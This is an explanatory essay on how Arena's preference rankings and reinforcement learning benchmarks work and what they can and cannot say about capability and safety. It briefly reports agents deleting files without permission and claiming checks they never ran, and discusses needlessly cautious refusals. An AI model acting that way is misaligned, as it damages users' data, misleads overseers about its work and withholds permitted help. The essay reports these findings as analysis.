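# Arena Rankings and Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: What They Show About AI Capability and Safety

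## Arena rankings, reinforcement learning benchmarks and the decisions they are used for

People who build, buy or write about artificial intelligence compare systems largely through rankings, mostly from arenas and reinforcement learning benchmarks. In an arena, people read two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A statistical method then turns many votes into Elo-style scores. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how often one competitor will beat the other. The best-known arena is called Arena, and other companies run their own, such as Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*. In a reinforcement learning benchmark, a system takes a series of actions in a game, a simulator or a software task, and a program usually scores the outcome.

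Arena rankings and reinforcement learning benchmarks both measure how well a system performs. Companies, journalists and customers often go further and treat the results as grounds for releasing a model or trusting it with real work.

### Models, agents and environments

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote out as in an ordinary program. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. Most models on today's leaderboards are language models, which take in and produce text in small pieces called tokens. Others make images or video.

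A model on its own only produces output. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results so that it can choose its next step. Arena offers such agents to the public. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), users have been able to connect their code repositories since 26 August 2026, and their Gmail, Google Drive and calendar since 27 October. The agent can then read from and act in those services within a single task.

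The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a Go board, an emulated video game or a copy of a company's code. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes in response. It may also return a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, such as points in a game, or 1 for a finished task and 0 for a failed one. One run from the starting position to the end is an episode, and the usual score for an episode is the sum of its rewards.

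Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect more reward over many episodes. A reinforcement learning benchmark uses the same set-up but need not train anything. The reward that would guide training is used as the score.

### One vote on Arena

*Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 conference poster by Arena's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes a single vote. A user types any question and sees two answers side by side, labelled only A and B. In the poster's example, A has misread the question, while B is correct and well organised, so the user clicks the button for B. The site then reveals which two models wrote the answers. Arena's *How It Works* describes the same steps today.

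Arena records only that one model beat another on one prompt. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all these results, giving each competitor one strength and choosing the strengths together to match the wins and losses as closely as possible. Nobody checks whether the user picked the right answer. The poster calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and on that view the user's preference is itself what should be measured.

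Arena's *FAQ* sets out the rules that keep voting blind. Votes count towards the ranking only if the user cast them while the models were anonymous. After each vote the site draws a new pair, even if the user stays in the same chat. Users can also choose two named models to compare side by side, but Arena keeps those votes for research and leaves them out of the leaderboard. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased and appear under codenames. Arena publishes such a model's score only if the developer later releases the model and it meets Arena's policy.

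Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from people who did not set out to compare models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site collects these votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

### One episode in a task environment

A task environment replaces the voter with a verifier, which is a program, person or model that determines whether a result counts as a success. Software repair is a typical case. In 2023 a group led from Princeton University released SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An agent's attempt at one of them goes roughly like this.

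1. The harness opens an isolated copy of the project as it stood before its maintainers fixed the bug, and hands the agent the bug report.
2. The agent searches the files, opens the likely culprit, and runs a short script to reproduce the failure. Each command is an action and each printout an observation.
3. It edits some lines, runs the script again, and perhaps tries a second fix when the first one breaks something else.
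4. It stops when it judges the work finished, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money.
5. The verifier runs the project's tests. Those that the original fix repaired must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. If every one does, the episode scores 1, and otherwise 0.

A leaderboard then pools the episodes. For example, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published a small leaderboard for developers who use the web framework Ruby on Rails, with 21 tasks and 63 runs per model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs, or 92%, and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If every task had three runs, as the totals suggest, the one task it never solved accounted for three of its five failures. Claude Opus 5 tied for first with 58 successes, and Claude Fable 5 came third, one run behind.

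An arena score measures a model only relative to its competitors, while a score of 58 out of 63 doesn't depend on other models. It does depend on the verifier and on whoever chose the 21 tasks. Arena now combines the two approaches in its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened on 4 June 2026. The leaderboard draws on real users' sessions but scores agents partly on behavioural signals, such as whether the user downloaded the file or had to ask again.

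### Where the two kinds came from

Reinforcement learning benchmarks are older than arena rankings and were first developed around games. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment, which gave dozens of Atari 2600 games a common interface. The agent receives the screen image, chooses joystick moves, and gets the change in the game's score as its reward. Two years later the London company DeepMind reported that one learning method, with the same settings for every game, had matched a professional games tester on many of the 49 Atari games it played. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one.

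Games suited reinforcement learning research because their rules determine who wins. When language models became good enough to use tools, researchers kept the episodes and automatic scoring but replaced games with work people might pay for, such as fixing code or finding things on websites. Early scores were low, with the best model fixing about 2% of the bugs in SWE-bench when the benchmark was released.

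Chatbot Arena dates from the same year. McKay, in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, traces it to the Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, where it was part of a research collective called LMSYS. By December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported, it had gathered 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, and the team had switched from updating ratings vote by vote, as chess federations do, to the more stable Bradley-Terry fit. The 2024 poster reported 1.5 million votes. That September the project moved to its own site because, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform needed independence. In the spring of 2025 its leaders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. On 28 January 2026 they renamed the platform Arena because, the company said, it had "outgrown the 'LM'" and covered far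 more than language models.

At the end of June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the platform had more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors, plus over 5 million agent turns a month. Arena's main text ranking on 10 June used about a twelfth of that number of votes, 6,820,793 across 366 models (Arena, 2026). Rankings for images, video and code presumably account for part of the difference, as do the side-by-side votes that Arena does not count. By 21 August the text ranking covered 394 models and had passed 7.9 million votes, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News. Arena added models on six of the seven days from 18 to 24 October.

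### Launches, headlines and purchases

Developers use Arena and benchmark results when they launch models. According to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), an anonymous image model that appeared on Arena on 12 August 2025 soon drew more votes than any model before it. Two weeks later Google released it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, though many people still know it by its test codename, Nano Banana. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, it cited the model's first-place score of 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Votes may also influence which models are released. LMArena told its users in June 2025 that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and "which ones get released".

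The press reports changes at the top of the rankings. In March 2024, Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported in its headline that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had pushed OpenAI's GPT-4 down to second place. But the table underneath listed both models at rank 1, with 1253 points for Claude and 1251 for GPT-4. With that gap, Claude would be expected to win barely more than 50 of 100 comparisons with GPT-4.

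Some coverage has since become more careful. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart from a Chinese technology news site, warns that the scores reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability, and tells readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties. In its chart for the last full week of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1527 points, plus or minus 10, on 4,255 votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth in that ranking but, at a slightly different setting, first in the web-development ranking, so a reader looking for the best model would have found a different one at the top of each.

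Evidence on purchasing is thinner. Felicis, a venture capital firm, wrote that companies rely on external evaluation "to guide high-stakes deployments", but its investment in Arena gives it a reason to think so. The people who publish rankings do present them for buyers. Arena lists the top performers at each price. On one version of that list, Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 at $40 per million tokens, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 1475 at 21 cents. Claude Fable 5 costs about 190 times as much, and based on those scores, users would prefer its answer about 54% of the time. Kryukov and Petrov likewise report cost alongside success rate. All of Claude Fable 5.1's runs cost $75, compared with $120 for Claude Opus 5, which was equally successful.

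In February 2026, Arena released Max, which uses more than 5 million votes to automatically send each prompt to the model that should handle it best.

### Able, safe, permitted

When LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026, Angelopoulos said in the company's announcement (LMArena, 2026), "We cannot deploy AI responsibly without knowing how it delivers value to humans." That is plausible, since a hospital that installs a useless system has wasted its money and perhaps harmed someone. But usefulness is only one of several conditions for responsible deployment. Whether people prefer a model, whether it is safe and whether we may use it are separate questions, though it is easy to treat a yes to the first as a yes to the others.

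Capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped. A test can easily understate it, since a poorly built harness or a badly worded prompt can make a model fail at a task it could have done.

A model's safety depends partly on its capability, because a model that cannot write a working cyberattack cannot be much help to an attacker. It also depends on propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it could do several things. For example, an agent with access to someone's files may be equally able to delete a folder without asking and to ask first, and the owner cares which it does. In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and found that even the leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they never performed (Arena, 2026).

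Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as trained refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. They can also affect a capability score. Kryukov and Petrov remark that Claude Fable 5.1 "does security work now". Such a change could come from new skill or from a developer loosening a refusal, and either would raise the success rate. A safety evaluation tests dangerous capability, propensity or safeguards and judges the result against a stated level of acceptable risk. Without that level, a tester can tell which of two models behaves better but not whether either behaves well enough.

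**Deployment authorisation** is a decision by an accountable body that people may release a given system, or use it for a given purpose under given conditions. The body might be a developer's release committee, a regulator where the law requires one, or the management of a hospital that wants to use the system. The decision applies to a particular use as much as to a particular model. A hospital could reasonably let a model draft appointment letters, with a clerk reading each one, but forbid it to suggest drug doses, even though its leaderboard rankings would be the same in both cases.

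## How votes become an arena score, and what the score can say

The gap between two models' arena scores, such as the 18 points between 1525 and 1507, gives the predicted chance that a user will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. Arena began with the Elo system and later replaced it with the Bradley-Terry model. Both use the same formula for that chance but fit the scores to the votes differently.

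### Updating after every vote

Write A and B for the ratings of two models. Elo's formula for the chance that the first beats the second is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. After each vote, the system compares the result with this forecast and moves the rating:

new A = A + K × (result − P(A beats B))

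The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw, and K is a constant that the organisers choose. Suppose K is 10 and a model rated 1500 is compared with one rated 1400. The higher-rated model gains 3.6 points if it wins and loses 6.4 if it loses, and its opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

This suits chess because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and a federation can update two ratings without going back over every past game. It worked less well on Arena. LMSYS found that the ratings varied considerably, and had to look for a K that kept the ranking steady but still let new models rise quickly. The ratings also depended on the order in which votes arrived, which LMSYS first addressed by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the resulting scores. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical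 Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that a score updated vote by vote never converges, which is useful if the models keep changing but a drawback if they stay the same.

### Fitting all the votes together

Unlike chess players, most language models stay the same after release, and one organisation holds the complete record of their contests. Both differences mattered to LMSYS, and they make the Bradley-Terry model suitable because it treats each competitor's strength as fixed and uses the whole record. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952.

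The method is maximum likelihood. Pick any set of scores, and the formula gives, for each recorded vote, the probability that the actual winner would win. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole record under those scores, and the best scores are the ones that make it as large as possible. In practice the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying:

log-likelihood = sum over all votes of log [1 / (1 + 10^((L − W)/400))]

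Here W and L are the scores of the winner and the loser of each vote. The sum is the same in any order, so the order of the votes no longer matters. At the solution, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins.

If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100, the fit puts A about 70 points above B and B about 70 above C. It also predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models although many pairs are seldom compared. For the same reason, the fit can rank models from very few comparisons. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Italian-language creative writing. A Llama 4 model had beaten a GPT-4.1 model, and OpenAI's o3 had beaten an Amazon model. The fit placed all four in a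 single order, although no model in the first pair had been compared with one in the second.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction. The scale therefore needs a fixed reference point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which Arena fixed the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1114 and measured the other models relative to it. The familiar range of scores, roughly 1000 to 1600, is meant to resemble chess ratings.

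Arena matches some pairs of models far more often than others. LMSYS designed its sampling to learn the ranking from as few votes as possible, and Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows extra battles for new and leading models. To compensate, Arena gives battles between rarely paired models more weight in the fit. The policy states that this keeps scores unbiased however Arena chooses the pairs. This claim is fair as far as the choice of opponents goes, but no weighting of pairs can correct for who votes or what they ask.

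### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, which pulls their scores closer together.

Arena publishes its text ranking both with and without ties. In late autumn 2026, the leader stood 249 points above a Llama 3 model in 310th place with ties included, and 356 points above it without them. Leaving out ties therefore raised the leader's predicted win rate against that model from 81% to 89%. The gap between first and second place was four points in one ranking and three in the other. The vote totals in the two rankings imply that a little under a quarter of the leader's battles were ties.

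Counting a draw as half a win makes sense if a draw means that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that it more often means the question was easy. They used real votes from 106,000 text battles, 24,000 search battles and 30,000 image battles, of which 30–40% were draws. They ran four rating systems through the battles in date order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

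They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the questions graded easiest and 1.35 times as likely on those graded most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings barely affected the chance of a draw.

These effects are modest, and they come from systems that update ratings after each vote, whereas Arena fits all the votes together. I still expect the main point to carry over, since a question such as the capital of France will produce a tie between a superb model and a mediocre one. An arena with more easy questions will have more ties and so a more compressed ranking, even if no model changes. Arena's own rules could have the opposite effect. Arena discards skipped votes from the battles it now inserts into ordinary chats, so those battles never produce a tie.

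### Margins of error

The figure after the ± sign on a leaderboard is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. Arena first calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. Its software repeatedly drew a random set of votes from the real ones, allowing duplicates, and fitted the scores again each time. A model's interval was the range containing the middle 95% of its scores. In July 2025 Arena replaced this method with an equation based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly the same intervals with much less computing. The extra weight on rare battles made the intervals wider, so more of them overlapped.

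More votes shrink a score's margin of error, but halving it takes about four times as many. The leader on one of Arena's smaller boards had 605 votes and a score of 1564 ±25. Models with 80,000 votes on the main text board have margins of about three points.

This kind of interval accounts for chance in which votes came in, but not for a lopsided set of voters or a formula that fits badly. It can also be too narrow if a few people cast many of the votes, because 100 votes from one person carry less information than one vote each from 100 people. Moondra and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check how often this happens, because the public data don't identify voters.

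### First place in October 2026

IT之家 (2026) published Arena's text ranking for the week of 5–11 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 second, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, sixteenth. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the score gaps.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
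| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 ±9 | 4,892 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±8 | 6,272 | 52.6% |
| 16 | Kimi K3 | 1488 ±5 | 30,351 | 55.3% |

The 52.6% includes half of the ties, so the leader wins outright less often than that. If a quarter of battles between the top two models end in a tie, the leader wins about 40 in 100 and loses about 35. It does only slightly better against the sixteenth model.

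Gemini 4 Argon's lead was probably real. The lower end of its interval was 1516 and the upper end of the runner-up's was 1515, so the rounded intervals just missed overlapping. If the two errors are roughly independent, the gap was 18 points, give or take 12, and the leader's expected share of votes against the runner-up was between 51% and 54%. An 18-point gap corresponds to a 52.6% share, and detecting that edge from direct contests alone would take around 1,400 votes between the two models. A headline calling Gemini 4 Argon "number one" would have been accurate that week but of very little help in choosing which model to use.

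It would also have become outdated quickly, because Gemini 4 Carbon soon took first place on Arena's list, with Argon second. In one version of that later list, the top two scored 1526 ±10 and 1522 ±5. With a four-point lead, the first model would be expected to win 50.6% of votes between the two.

To show this uncertainty, Arena announced a method on 14 November 2025 that gives every model a raw rank, which is its place in order of score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best place it could plausibly hold to the worst. The best place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the October figures, Gemini 4 Argon's spread was first to first, and Claude Opus 5.5's ran from second to ninth or lower.

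The spread is clearly better than a bare rank, but Arena's rule for ties is loose. It treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. On the later board, the leader's spread was 1–3 and the fourth model's was 3–10, so the rule counts them as tied, even though the leader's lowest plausible score (1516) was above the fourth model's highest (1513). Scores and margins are a better way to compare two particular models.

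In December 2025 LMArena also released Arena-Rank, the code behind its leaderboards, under an open licence. Anyone can download a public set of votes, fit the Bradley-Terry model in a few lines of code and get scores with 95% intervals. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic and try other assumptions, but they can't fully reproduce the live ranking because LMArena releases only a fraction of its data.

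### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues, who were outside researchers, used the public votes to look for the smallest number whose removal would put a different model in first place. They couldn't try every subset, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to the remaining votes.

Removing just two votes from an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because they are so unlikely given the scores. When a model loses a match that the formula expected it to win 90% of the time, the loss counts against it as 0.9 of a win, compared with 0.5 in an even match. Removing three votes changed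 which models were in the top five.

Changing the leader took more votes in other rankings: 18 of 10,501 in an arena for web development, 28 of 29,845 in one for questions about images, and 61 of 24,469 in one for search. It took the most in MT-bench, where experts judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions: 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions explain the difference. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gap between first and second place may be larger in a short list.

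It is easy to make too much of the two votes. Huang and colleagues picked them because they would do the most damage, and losing two votes at random would almost never matter. The leaders were close relatives with nearly equal scores, and any near-tie will flip if someone removes the right evidence. In basketball, the same test changed the top team by removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games. The more troubling result concerns the intervals. In some arenas, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for the margins of error, and it lost that position when a small fraction of votes went. (Adding false votes on purpose is a separate problem, which belongs with the other ways of distorting a ranking.)

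### One number for every language and task

A Bradley-Terry score assumes that a model is equally strong for everyone. Moondra and colleagues tested this on 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from Arena's public data, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking, then hundreds of separate ones for particular languages, language families and tasks.

Rankings varied greatly by language. Across the rankings for language families, the top five models on the global list moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of those five, ranked last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Grouping votes by task alone changed the rankings much less, but some combinations of language and task, such as coding in English and creative writing in German, had different models in first place.

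Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is "largely misleading", but some of their evidence is weaker than it seems. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each of these votes can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. The same share would cancel if the stronger model in each pair won 64% of the time, which is a respectable edge. They also found that the global ranking assigned the actual winner at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of votes. But Arena deliberately matches similar models, so even good forecasts should rarely go that high.

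The paper's alternative is a set of five rankings, which together account for over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. A vote counts if any one of the five predicted it well, so five rankings that disagree with one another have a considerable advantage over a single ranking. The paper also scores each ranking on the votes used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. With so little data, a fit will find sharp differences partly by chance. Random groups of votes showed smaller differences than language groups, so chance is unlikely to explain everything, but a test on votes kept out of the fit would be more convincing. The paper also incorrectly gives a 53% chance of winning for a 50-point lead, where the 400-point formula gives 57%.

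What survives still matters to anyone choosing a model. A ranking built mostly on votes in other languages could badly mislead a company in Cairo that serves customers in Arabic. Tasks mattered less than languages in that study, but they can matter a good deal for a single model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was around 31st on the overall text board in late 2026 but 13th on one of Arena's narrower boards. Its expected share of votes against the leader was 43% on the overall board and 47% on the narrower one.

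### Models, voters and prompts that change

Fitting old and new votes together also assumes that nothing important has changed between them, but models sometimes change. LMSYS originally pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts the March version would win 57% of votes between the two. LMSYS could not tell whether users preferred the older version, because the mix of users might have shifted over the summer, or the older version might have benefited from being withdrawn before stronger competitors arrived. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

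Developers can also change a model they host without announcing it. Arena sometimes excludes a model's earlier votes from its score. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

The prompts shift as well. After the image model Nano Banana drew crowds to the site, people began asking for pictures in the arena for questions about images, where the models could not generate them. Arena had to filter those requests out. The battles drawn from ordinary chats changed the mix again and brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit to keep these biases from distorting the models' scores.

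Arena also uses other filters to exclude votes. It reported in July 2025 that limiting repeats of very common prompts removed about 10% of votes, and that excluding conversations in which users tried to identify the model removed up to 4% more. Since September 2025, it has also excluded people whose voting looks arbitrary. These filters are sensible, but each can change scores without any model getting better or worse. Adjustments for style and factual accuracy, which concern what voters reward, can do the same.

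### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Some groups of competitors have no consistent order. If model A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, each model wins half its battles. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong each time. More data would not help, because one number per model cannot represent a cycle. Such cycles occur among programs that play Go.

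Preference cycles can arise in an arena even if every voter is consistent. Suppose there are three equally large groups of users. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two thirds of all users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The three models would get equal scores, although no user thinks they are equal. A real arena is unlikely to be so symmetrical, but differences like those Moondra and colleagues found between languages could produce milder cycles. Readers could see these cycles in a table of results for each pair of models, but not in the single column of scores.

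### The best of whatever is in the pool

Even a perfect fit would rank models only against one another. Suppose every model in an arena were a medical chatbot that often recommended dangerous doses. Voters would prefer the ones that did so less often or gave more pleasant explanations. The top model might lead by 200 points with a tiny margin of error, even though a hospital should use none of them.

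Voters can mark both answers as bad. Moondra and colleagues left those votes out of their analysis. A ranking that counted them as ties would only pull the two models' scores together. However many there were, they couldn't lower every model's score, because the scale has no fixed zero. An arena could separately publish how often voters rejected both answers, which would at least compare the models with the voters' own minimum standard.

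## What people vote for

A vote on Arena records which of two answers a person preferred just after reading them. For many requests, no one can judge the answers better than the person who asked. Someone who asks for a birthday poem for her sister, or a shorter version of her own email, can see whether she got what she wanted. She can also tell whether an answer is clear and addresses her question.

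But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may well prefer a confident, tidy, wrong answer to a dull, correct one. Voters also can't foresee the consequences of the advice, and they have little reason to weigh harm to other people. They don't give reasons for their votes, so a vote alone doesn't show whether they chose an answer for its accuracy or its charm. Since 2024, Arena has tried to separate the two, first by adjusting for style and later by checking facts.

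### Style control

The Chatbot Arena team began adjusting for style in August 2024 to find out why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, style control, which adds stylistic features of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model.

1. For each battle, count the tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists in both answers.
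2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.
3. Rescale these differences so that the effects of length, headers, bold and lists are comparable.
4. Fit the models' strengths and the effects of style together, choosing the values that best predict the votes:

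log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (length effect × length difference) + similar terms for headers, bold and lists

5. Rank the models by their strengths alone.

If a model wins mainly when it writes more than its opponent, the length term accounts for many of those wins, and the model's estimated strength is lower.

Length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold. If the rescaling makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one unit longer than that of an equally strong model wins 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale. When the rankings were adjusted for these effects, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. The leader,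 a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

Style control can remove credit for quality as well as style. A worked explanation of a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be right, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and correctness on votes. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. In August 2025, Arena also found that style had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, and returned its search ranking to the plain Bradley-Terry fit while it studied them.

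The original version also didn't adjust for tone. In a later analysis, Arena used a Google model to label the tone of each answer, then added tone and the number of emojis to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. After this change, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. None of these adjustments accounts for whether an answer is true, so a false answer that is short and neutral in tone still gets full credit for the votes it wins.

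### Two million claims

On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that includes a direct measure of accuracy. Arena took a random sample of real battles, roughly 130,000 from its text arena and 40,000 from its search arena, and split the answers into individual claims. It kept only claims checkable on the web, such as the US president's age but not whether he is doing a good job. That left more than 2 million claims, 1.3 million of them from text battles.

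A system of AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena corrected the estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. By this measure, 87% of claims in text battles and 89% in search battles were true. Text answers contained five claims on average, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers.

Each battle with checkable claims now has a second result besides the vote. The answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie when those claims are broadly true and a loss for that answer when they are broadly false. Arena then looks for the single set of scores that makes this total as small as possible:

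total misfit = (1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the fact-checks

Here w is the factuality weight, and misfit is the negative log-likelihood in the ordinary fit. Arena also adds a small penalty on extreme scores. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the default weight of 25% is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting what people like. That seems a sensible compromise, but it is a judgement about how much accuracy matters, and a hospital and a comedy writer should choose different weights. When the ranking opened, users couldn't change the weight, and they had to switch the ranking on themselves because the default ranking still used only votes.

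As the weight increased, scores for OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady. Scores for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady, while those for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models' scores also fell. Newer models were not always more factual. The Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most factual in July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the most factual Opus until version 4.8. Nearly every company's models became more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's also became steadily more factual. These results predate the models at the top of the rankings in late 2026.

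Across all models, preference and factuality were only weakly correlated. Arena points out that a refusal contains no false claims but loses votes, while a long answer full of claims looks thorough and wins votes, even though each added claim increases the chance of an error. Voters may punish the errors they notice and miss most of the rest, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that they are indifferent to errors. Measuring how often the more accurate answer won within the same battle would tell us more about voters.

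The fact-checking is automated. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, which is plausible for people checking facts outside their own field. But if the models are wrong about a whole subject, checking more claims will only repeat the mistake. Arena calls the checks "very pedantic", and the score is an average that weights all claims equally. An answer with nine correct facts about a drug and one wrong dose would score about the same as one with nine correct facts and one wrong publication date.

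### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer usually loses the vote. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to find refusals in the rest. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and some of the others were ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Models won more often, 16% of the time, when they said they lacked the ability or information to help.

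Suppose a model is otherwise as good as its rivals but refuses one prompt in 20 that they answer, and gets 4% of the votes on those prompts. Its overall share of votes falls from 50% to 47.7%, which lowers its rating by about 16 points. For comparison, Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 18 points in October 2026.

Some of those lost votes are deserved. A novelist who asks how a poison works and gets a lecture has good reason to prefer the other model. But if someone asks how to get into a former partner's phone, and one model declines while the other explains, the only voter is the person who wanted the instructions. Pasch found that refusals fared better when the request was clearly harmful, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked. Still, a vote doesn't show whether a refusal was justified. LMSYS suggested that style control could include words associated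 with refusal, but that would also raise the scores of needlessly cautious models.

Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that Pasch's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing, because the models that refuse most may differ in other ways too. Kireyev instead used the randomness in how models produce text, which makes the same model sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. He compared how often people sent another message in each case, using logs of conversations with 15 mostly older models. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect.

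The raw figures would have exaggerated how much refusals drive users away. For one model, Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. Users who stay are not necessarily satisfied. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request.

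Developers can make refusals less annoying without having models fully comply. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found in an experiment that giving general information without the details needed to act on it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Nine leading models rarely did this on their own. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most models still gave ethical reasons for refusing, in a way that shifted blame onto the user. Refusals on ethical grounds lost the most votes in Pasch's data.

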